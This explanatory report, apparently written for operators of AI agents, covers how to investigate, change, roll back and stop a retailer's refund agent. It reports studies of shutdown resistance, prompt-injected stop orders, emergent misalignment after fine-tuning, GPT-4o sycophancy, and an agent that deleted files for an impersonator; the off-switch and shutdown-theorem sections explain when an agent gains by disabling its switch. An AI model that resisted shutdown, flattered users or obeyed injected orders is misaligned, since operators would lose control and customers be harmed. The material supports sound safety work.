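Internal tests need the model's activations, so only the provider or someone running an open-weight model can do them. If the retailer uses a hosted model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, it would have to ask the provider to investigate. Testing an open model on the same complaint would show how the open model decides, which may be quite different from how the hosted model does. Reruns require only the ability to send requests, and they work even if the provider hides the trace.

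| Evidence | Cost | Who can get it | What it can establish about a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Almost nothing beyond reading time | Operators of open-weight models; customers of hosted models usually get a summary | A possible reason, and sometimes an open statement of a plan |
| Action log | Storage and some setup | Any operator whose harness keeps one | What the agent did, but not why |
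| Counterfactual rerun | Tens to thousands of extra runs, plus the work of replaying tools | Any operator who saved the inputs and can still use the same model version | That an input changes how often the agent makes a decision, under the tested conditions |
| Internal test | Specialists and computing power | Providers and operators of open-weight models | From reading activations, a lead to follow up; from changing them, that part of the model affects the decision |

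An operator with an open-weight model still needs time and expertise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for several open models, but training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, after an initial training stage. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and an agent's job can easily exceed that. Staff would have to choose which moments to examine, and a rerun can help. Once the retailer knows that the postcode matters, it can start with the activations where the agent reads the postcode.

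## Changing an agent's behaviour after deployment

Now that the retailer knows the postcode affects refusals, its staff could tell the agent to ignore postcodes, have the harness remove them from order records before the model reads them, or train the model on better examples. These fixes differ in speed, in who can make them and in whether they affect complaints the agent is already working on. The table lists the main options, roughly from quickest to slowest.

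| What changes | Who can change it | When it takes effect | Effect on runs already under way | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message during a run | User or operator, if the harness accepts messages | Next request to the model | Reaches that run only | Send a correction, though the old message stays in the context |
| Saved workflow state | Operator | When the run resumes | Reaches only the runs that staff edit | Resume from the original saved state |
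| Memory | Operator, and often the user or the agent | When the harness next loads it | Usually none | Restore an earlier copy |
| Standing instructions | Operator; the provider in its own products | Next run, or next request if the harness reloads them | Depends on the harness | Restore the earlier text |
| Tool permissions | Operator | Next tool call | Reaches all runs if the harness checks the current setting at each call | Restore the earlier setting |
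| Steering vector | Whoever runs the model | Next token | Reaches all runs on that model | Set its strength to zero |
| Edits to particular weights | Whoever holds the weights | When the servers load the edited model | Reaches later requests to that model | Reload the saved weights |
| Fine-tuning | Provider, or an operator with access to training | After training and testing | None until the harness switches models | Switch back |
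| Replacing the model | Operator; the provider can also withdraw a model | First request after the switch, but testing may take weeks | Depends on the harness | Switch back, if the old model is still available |

### Messages during a run

A new message reaches the model with the next request, so it can't affect reasoning already running on the provider's servers. The harness can either wait for the model to finish or cancel the request and start again. *A remote control for your agents* (2026), a product page from Restate, which makes software for running agents, describes cancelling and restarting for chat agents whose users send a new message mid-job.

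Models don't always make good use of information that arrives late. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight models maths and programming problems with a wrong or missing detail. They stopped the reasoning partway through, inserted a correction and let the model continue. In one problem, a jury gave each band a score from 0 to y, and the correction raised the minimum score to 1.

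Accuracy fell by as much as 60% when the correction came late. When the correction came 30% of the way through, roughly 80% of the errors came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questioned the correction and carried on with the original problem. It did this even though its instructions were to expect corrections and use them.

The researchers then added a few sentences in the model's own voice, confirming that the correction came from the user. This solved the problem on two easier sets of maths questions but only partly solved it on harder maths and programming. Continuing after a correction usually took fewer tokens than starting again.

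Asking a model to hurry can also backfire. On hard tasks, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy by up to 30%.

These experiments did not include agents that use tools. The researchers also inserted the corrections into the model's reasoning, which isn't possible with hosted models. A message between two tool calls may work better. Still, if staff tell the agent mid-run to stop refunding a certain kettle, they should check its next few tool calls. If a mistake would be expensive, they should also change its permissions.

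### Saved state and memory

Many harnesses save a checkpoint after each step, which records what the run has done and the information it has gathered so far. LangChain's *Use time-travel* explains how this works in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agent workflows. An operator can open an earlier checkpoint, change a value and resume from there. Developers can also set a breakpoint, which pauses the run before a chosen step so that someone can edit its state.

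Suppose the agent is about to refuse a refund for a toaster because it recorded the wrong delivery date. Staff can correct the date in the saved state and resume the run, and the agent won't have to look up the order again.

However, editing the state does not reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as sending money. LangGraph starts a new branch from the checkpoint and keeps the original history, which is useful for an investigation. Every step after the checkpoint runs again, including model requests and calls to outside services. If staff go back to a point before the agent issued a refund, the agent may issue a second one. They can avoid this by marking the refund step as complete, so that the run continues after it.

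Helper agents make this harder. By default, LangGraph treats a nested workflow as a single step, so staff have to repeat all of a helper's work instead of resuming from the middle, unless the developers gave the helper its own checkpoints beforehand.

Restate's software keeps a journal of completed steps for the same purpose. Operators can pause many runs, install corrected code and resume the runs without repeating finished work. In the company's example, an insurance claim fails at the currency conversion after three people have approved it. Staff fix the conversion and restart from that step, which preserves the approvals. This description comes from the vendor, so an operator should try the software on a few test cases before depending on it.

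Memory, unlike saved state, consists of notes that the harness keeps between runs and adds to later contexts. These notes can outlast the problem that produced them. For example, during the weeks when postcodes affected refusals, the retailer's agent might have saved a note that customers in one area often make false claims. Removing postcodes from the order records would not delete that note.

There is some evidence that saved memories can make a model's bad behaviour worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, after a failed update to GPT-4o, users' saved memories sometimes worsened the model's excessive agreeableness, although the company had no evidence that this happened broadly. Operators should therefore record which run wrote each memory, so that they can find and delete those from a bad period.

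### Why a permission is stronger than an instruction

An instruction is text in the model's context. It makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, but so does everything else in the context, including the customer's email. The model may misread the instruction or give more weight to something else, and the harness may drop it when summarising a long conversation. In the self-doubt experiment, for example, the models often didn't accept corrections, despite clear instructions to do so.

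A permission, by contrast, is a rule that the harness applies to each tool call:

if refund > £100 and no member of staff has approved it, reject the call

A refund limit enforced by the harness applies regardless of how the model reasoned or how persuasive the customer was. If the harness reads the current limit at every call, a new limit also applies to runs that started under the old one. Changing the limit doesn't reverse refunds that the harness has already sent, and helper agents with their own harnesses need the same change.

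The rule also covers only what its code checks. A £100 limit on each refund lets through two refunds of £70 for the same coffee machine. To prevent this, the harness has to compare the total refunded for an order with the limit. No simple rule can decide whether a photo shows damage, so the retailer still needs instructions for matters of judgement. Permissions work best for amounts, recipients and types of action, which a program can check. Withdrawing the agent's credentials is a more drastic step, suited to emergencies.

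The retailer's best fix for the postcode problem is probably to keep the postcode from the model. If the model were only told to ignore the postcode, it would still be in the context and could influence the decision without appearing in the trace. The harness would have to remove postcodes from email signatures as well as order records. Even then, the model might infer the area from a street name, so staff should repeat the counterfactual rerun after the change.

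### Steering vectors

Whoever runs the model can also change its activations directly. A steering vector is a direction that they add to the activations to strengthen or weaken a trait, such as caution. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, use this formula:

new activation = old activation + α × n × v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1; n adjusts for the typical size of activations at that layer; and α sets the strength. Researchers find v as they would for a probe, by subtracting the average activation on prompts that suppress the trait from the average on prompts that express it. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

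Steering usually changes more than the intended trait. Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. Steering each behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the particular directions used, not from disturbing the model in general.

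Many of the side effects reflected the same trade-off between long, helpful answers and short ones. Others were harder to guess. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The researchers used the unsteered model to predict whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and were right in 68% to 78% of the cases they flagged. Such predictions can help choose what to test, but they are not accurate enough to replace testing.

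Operators with open-weight models may get better results from a good prompt. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods of making two small Gemma models express a given concept. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 on expression of the concept, relevance to the user's request and fluency. The table shows some of the changes for the smaller model on 50 concepts.

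| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that another model wrote for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Steering with a simple difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR, a steering method that uses training | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

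A-PSR produced more of the concept than the best prompt but lost more than four times as much relevance. Every steering method that beat that prompt on the concept also did more overall damage across a wider set of eleven side effects. The overall score weights all eleven equally, so an operator who cares about only a few of them might prefer steering. Steering also has an adjustable strength, which a prompt lacks. Both models were small, and larger ones may respond differently to prompts and steering.

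Ordinary ability tests can miss serious side effects of steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that most scores on two knowledge tests hardly changed under steering, but jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) succeeded more often. Anyone who steers a deployed model should therefore rerun its safety tests as well as its ability tests.

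### Edits to particular weights

Model editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question, for example to correct a single mistake. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods under realistic conditions on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong. The average success rate was 38.5% and the best method reached 61%, whereas earlier studies had reported around 96%.

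Most of the gap came from two features of the earlier tests. The testers gave the edited model the correct preceding words at each step of its answer, so one wrong word could not lead to another. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid any later errors. An edited model could give the right name, then contradict itself, and still pass.

A deployed model would need many corrections over time. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate was about 10%. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) says repeated editing is difficult because small unintended changes accumulate and later edits can partly overwrite earlier ones.

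Yang's team used older, small models, and current methods may do better. But the retailer has little reason to edit the model's weights when its refund window changes from 30 days to 60. It can change the number in the instructions, where staff can read it, and have the harness check the delivery date.

### Fine-tuning and unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. It suits habits that are hard to describe in an instruction, but it can also change unrelated behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to unrelated questions then sometimes expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

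The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had chosen for their interesting answers, but 6% on the 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. The models then completed 240 sentences, including one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

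GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. This is only mildly reassuring, because the two consistently affected models are very large, and operators often choose large models for difficult agent work.

Stopping the training early reduced misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the open-weight models during training and looked for the last copy without significant misalignment. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the coding task. In one DeepSeek run, it came after 8 of 40 training steps. But misalignment too slight to detect could still matter in an agent that makes thousands of decisions. An early-stopped Qwen model also still behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts.

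Fine-tuning on risky or harmful data can make a model misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial data. Better initial training may not prevent this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models with different initial training, including one with extra material on well-behaved AI, and all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

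*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical about how robust the effect is. The researchers also produced misalignment, but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the data. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to repair a model almost immediately. After correcting for length, the researchers could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

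Attempts to repair badly fine-tuned models have had mixed results. Steering the misaligned Llama model towards honesty reduced its misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, still far above the original 0%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three repair methods reduced misalignment, but particular prompts, including harmless ones, could still trigger it. Steering can also cause misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers measured how harmful fine-tuning had shifted a model's activations, then applied the same shift to the original model, which made it misaligned too.

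After a bad fine-tune, the operator should therefore go back to the earlier model rather than try to train the fault away. The retailer's old refund records are much less harmful than the data in these experiments, so its model is more likely to learn to repeat staff mistakes in those records than to develop a wish for world domination.

### How long real changes took to reverse

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each described a change they later had to reverse, and the dates show how long the problems lasted.

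| Change | Went live | Company's response | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | Changed the prompt late on 27 April; rolled back the model on 28–29 April | 4 to 5 days |
| Prompt change to Grok | 14 May 2025 | Fixed the same day | A few hours |
| Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | Reversed on 7 April | 34 days |
| Code that discarded Claude Code's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Fixed on 10 April | 15 days |
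| Instruction to keep Claude Code's text short | 16 April 2026 | Reversed on 20 April | 4 days |

An OpenAI update caused GPT-4o to flatter users, reinforce their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company believes the behaviour came from combining several changes that had each looked good alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

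The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The problem turned out to be sycophancy, which the company had no release test for and which the trial rewarded. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI later changed the prompt first, because that was quick and removed much of the harm. Restoring the old model then took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

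The Grok case shows that a method for changing an agent quickly can also cause trouble quickly. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone at xAI changed the chatbot's prompt without the required review. Newsday (2025) reports that Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or a streaming service. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours. xAI took nearly two days to explain them.

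xAI promised tighter review and began publishing Grok's prompts. But after another failure that July, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for it did not appear in the published history. He recommended that xAI update the public record automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. Operators need the same discipline with their private records, because a version history is of little use if it differs from what the agent actually received.

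The Claude Code case is the most relevant to operators because it concerns an agent that does long jobs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three separate changes, none of which altered the model.

In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but Claude seemed less intelligent to users. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and the company eventually reversed the change.

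The second change was meant to discard Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the program discard it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool calls. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made the bug harder to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

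The third change was a prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing showed no problem. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and found that the instruction had made the agent worse at coding, with a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. In all these cases, how obvious the fault was seems to have mattered more than how quickly the company could undo it. Anyone could see that Grok was talking about South Africa in a conversation about baseball, but users could not easily tell a slightly worse coding agent from a run of difficult tasks. These are the companies' own accounts of their mistakes, but they are fairly credible because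 the dates they give reflect badly on the companies.

### A sound procedure for making changes

The retailer could avoid much of this trouble with a routine like the following:

1. Give a version number to every layer, including the model, reasoning effort, instructions, tool descriptions, permissions, memory and the harness's own code. Record all of them in the action log for each run.
2. Change one layer at a time where possible. Run the old and new versions on recorded cases, with stored tool results in place of live tools.
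3. Send a small, random share of live cases to the new version.
4. Compare the two versions on measures chosen in advance, including some that the change should not affect.
5. Increase the share gradually, and keep the old version ready to take over.

The recorded cases should include unusual ones. The bug in Claude Code appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test set of short, uninterrupted jobs would have missed it. The retailer should include cases that waited overnight for a customer's reply, long cases in which the harness had summarised the context, and the coffee-machine case with its split refund.

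Recorded cases can't show how customers will react to the new version, so the retailer also needs a live trial. Suppose it sends 10% of its 2,000 daily cases to the new version, and customers dispute 4% of that version's decisions, compared with 2% of the old one's. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the new version has to handle about:

7.84 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 9) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 795 cases

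The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection, and the 9 is there because the old version handles nine times as many cases as the new one. At 200 cases a day, the trial takes four days, plus the time customers take to complain.

Rare failures are harder to catch. If the new version makes a serious mistake in one case in 1,000, a trial of 800 cases has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰) of including even one such mistake. The retailer should therefore keep strict permissions during the trial and continue to watch for problems afterwards. A larger trial doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. For example, OpenAI could have tested its agreeable GPT-4o on many more people and still found only that they liked it.

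Anthropic has adopted several similar measures since its three faulty changes. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the agent less capable also go through a waiting period and a gradual release. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, because the internal version had helped hide one of the faults.

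The retailer also has to decide what happens to unfinished cases when it switches versions. Letting them finish on the old version keeps each case consistent and makes the two versions easier to compare. But if the old version is causing harm, staff should instead pause the runs, install the fix and check the saved state before resuming, because it may still contain the old version's mistakes.

Similarly, rolling back restores the agent's earlier configuration but doesn't undo refunds and emails that have already gone out, and memory may still contain notes from the faulty version. Staff can use the version numbers in the log to find the affected cases.

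The earlier configuration may also depend on a model that is no longer available. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access to Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July, according to Perez. Until then, an operator whose agent ran on Fable 5 needed a different model, and instructions and permissions the operator had already tested with it.

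## Will an agent accept being stopped? Theory and laboratory tests

Before staff can install a fix on a running agent, they usually have to stop it. They can tell it to stop, but that works only if the model complies. Long before today's agents existed, researchers used mathematics to study whether a capable agent would comply. More recently, they have tested real models.

### Why an agent might avoid a stop

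An agent has a reason to avoid shutdown if it has a goal that it can't pursue once it is off, even if it has no fear of death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the retailer's agent aimed only to resolve as many complaints as possible, a halt at 10:40 would leave it with fewer resolved by the evening. Shutdown would interfere with many other goals too, so philosophers call self-preservation instrumentally convergent, meaning that it is useful for many different ends.

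*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a small mathematical model by Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. Only the rooms leave it with further choices. For most goals the agent might have, one of those choices is better than shutdown, so the best plan usually avoids shutting down.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent can have several goals. If it also values what people want, stopping may serve its goals better overall, even if it never delivers the coffee. The coffee argument therefore gives a single-minded agent a reason to avoid being stopped, but we can infer little from it about how strong that reason is in a model trained to be helpful.

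### What an agent learns from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid stops through reinforcement learning, in which it finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The designers still want the robot to fetch boxes, but it may learn that going outside brings less reward than staying in.

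Whether it does depends on how it updates its estimates. Let Q(s, a) be the future reward it expects from action a in situation s. After each action it receives a reward r and reaches a new situation s′. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, then update the estimate as follows:

Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q(s′, any action)]

Sarsa: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, action actually taken)]

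Here α sets the speed of learning and γ sets how much future reward counts. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the robot values going outside at 9. Once it is outside, carrying boxes is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0. It goes out, earns nothing for that step, and a person immediately shuts it down:

Q-learning: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 9

Sarsa: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 4.5

Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available action, so the forced shutdown doesn't affect the estimated value of going outside. Sarsa uses the action the robot took, so one shutdown halves that estimate, and after enough shutdowns in the rain the robot stays indoors.

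Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that despite interruptions, the agent eventually learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but it becomes so if its update uses the action the agent would have chosen itself. The proof requires the agent to keep exploring, so early in training the button must sometimes fail to interrupt it, which is awkward for an emergency stop. The chance that the button works then rises towards 100%.

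Language models first learn by predicting text. Developers then train them with reinforcement learning, mostly using policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model directly towards behaviour that earned reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, groups these methods with Sarsa as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes helps. The retailer's agent won't learn to avoid stops while it works, because its weights don't change during that time. The risk arises if the provider trains a model on runs in which being stopped reduced its reward.

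All this concerns what an agent learns from being stopped, not whether it can be stopped. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that designers can make any agent interruptible by overriding its actions.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The agent is considering an action worth u to the person. It can act at once, which yields u, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off.

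A person who judges correctly will allow the action only if u is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)], where E means the average over everything the agent thinks possible, and:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the agent can do alone. Waiting is never worse, because the person removes the bad cases.

Suppose the retailer's agent wants to refund everyone who bought a certain toaster. It thinks there is an 80% chance that this is worth +10 to the retailer and a 20% chance that it is worth −20:

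acting = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

waiting = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth less:

waiting = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This beats acting if, and only if, e is below one third. The same trade-off appears in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

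The type of mistake also matters, since in the retailer example, staff who block harmless actions give the agent a stronger reason to bypass them than staff who approve almost everything. In Anthropic's approval experiment, testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If the retailer's staff let through the same share of bad actions but never blocked a good one, waiting would be worth 8 − 4 × 0.864 ≈ 4.5, still slightly more than the 4 from acting. But if they blocked more than half of the good actions, waiting would be worth less than 4, even if they caught every bad one.

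The agent has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about u. If it is certain that u is +10, acting yields 10 and waiting yields 10 × (1 − e), so any chance of human error is a reason to disable the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, with an imperfect person, the agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Resisting shutdown is sometimes reasonable. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would not want a self-driving car to offer its off switch to a toddler. Designers can't simply make the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose its actions badly.

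The game covers a single decision, and the person's choice is the agent's only source of information about u. With another source, the agent might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. The result is also hard to apply to a language model. Nobody writes the agent's uncertainty about u or its opinion of the staff's judgement into the model, so the retailer can't look them up.

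### The shutdown theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that suggest these properties are hard to combine. The first applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
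- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind a shift in probability from one to the other.
- Its preferences are consistent, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.

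Such an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers to keep running, and will try to get someone to press it if it prefers to shut down. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone presses the button if the agent leaves it alone, and a 2% chance if the agent interferes. An agent that prefers to keep running can raise its chance of running from 90% to 98% by interfering, and none of the six conditions gives it a reason not to.

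The agent would be safe if it had no preference about the button, but the second theorem makes that unlikely for a useful agent. In Thornley's example, an agent can find between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and it prefers more facts among runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank any two outcomes or treat them as exactly equal, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

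The third theorem concerns how much an agent will sacrifice to prevent a shutdown. An agent that would give up 50 facts now to find 101 later may also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. Long jobs require patient agents, and the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice.

Thornley's proposed solution is an agent that doesn't rank every pair of outcomes. It would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between a short run and a long one, so it would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Thorstad describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in simple grid games. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game and chose between lengths almost at random.

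Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 10, an agent with no preference between them picks each half the time and averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent takes the long game and gets 10. The retailer would have little use for an agent with no preference between finishing the inbox and quitting at noon.

Developers could also train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, so that the third condition would no longer hold. Thornley doubts this would be reliable, because developers can train only against the kinds of interference they think of, and the dislike may be too weak when a lot is at stake. A large penalty for interfering doesn't fully solve this either. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task.

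Thorstad is more optimistic, arguing that an order to stop is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also see a difference between carrying on and carrying on after someone has told it to stop. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something it has found, but drops it on command. This is a good objection to the claim that capable agents will generally resist being stopped, but it is less helpful to an operator, who would need to know that a particular model would obey as the dog does. The best available evidence is how models behave in tests.

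### What laboratory tests have found

In the best-known experiment, Schlatter and colleagues had 13 models solve maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to shut down. Some interfered with the shutdown and kept working. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, while Perez puts the highest rate at 97%. Thorstad thinks the results for most of the other models count more against widespread resistance than for it. With instructions to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

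Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, replied that the instructions were unclear because the models had been told both to finish the problems and to shut down. When the researchers explained to the models how to comply, three leading models stopped resisting entirely. The same happened when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. If the models had a drive for self-preservation, that news should have increased their resistance, so conflicting instructions better explain the behavior of those three models.

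That is reassuring about the models' motives, but staff may give unclear orders in an emergency. They also cannot rely on an instruction written in advance. Perez notes that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, where operators normally put their rules, than when it was in the user's message.

Resistance seems to be less common in ordinary situations. Perez cites *The Shadow Self* (2026), a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, in which resisting shutdown had one of the lowest misalignment rates, at 15.8%, compared with 26% for avoiding effort. A rate of 15.8% would still be far too high for an emergency stop.

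*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on current models. The team, which includes Thornley, took recorded coding jobs and inserted stop orders at ten points, in six wordings. The model could have the harness check the order's digital signature before responding. In 63,000 tests across seven models, the failure-to-stop rate was 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the set of jobs.

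The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid an unauthorised order in a file or query result that the agent read. The right response to the hidden order was to ignore it. The table shows the results for the set of jobs with the most failures.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Obeyed a hidden, unauthorised order |
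|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 always stopped when it could check the signature on a stop order, but ignored nearly a quarter of the orders when it couldn't. This looks more like caution about unverified messages than an attempt to keep running.

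Failures are harder to excuse when the harness has already confirmed that the order to stop is genuine, as it had in 61% of the failures in a set of real developers' sessions. Some models explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 received an order to stop with a note that the token budget was almost used up, it took the low budget as a reason to hurry. Some failures were trivial, such as when a model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Without the signature check, the agent carried on without refusing in 77% of the failures, which a harness that detected only refusals would miss.

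The chance that at least one agent fails to stop also grows with the number of agents. If the retailer has ten agents and each independently fails to stop 3.6% of the time, the chance that at least one keeps going is 1 − 0.964¹⁰ ≈ 31%.

### Agents that stop for the wrong person

Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the better models at obeying genuine orders, but it also obeyed 26 of the 32 hidden ones. Qwen obeyed fewer of the hidden orders, but also fewer of the genuine ones. Without a way to check who is giving the order, a model that stops more readily for its operator may also stop more readily for an attacker.

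Perez describes a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of deployed agents. A stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. It had judged who he was mainly by the display name and the tone of the conversation.

The retailer's agent reads messages from strangers all day, and any of them could sign an email "Head of Operations" and tell it to stop issuing refunds. So the harness, not the model, should check who is giving the order, for example by accepting stop orders only from staff who have logged in to a separate control page. A stop order should also do nothing except stop the agent. The stranger did the most harm by getting files deleted and gaining privileges, and an emergency stop should involve neither.

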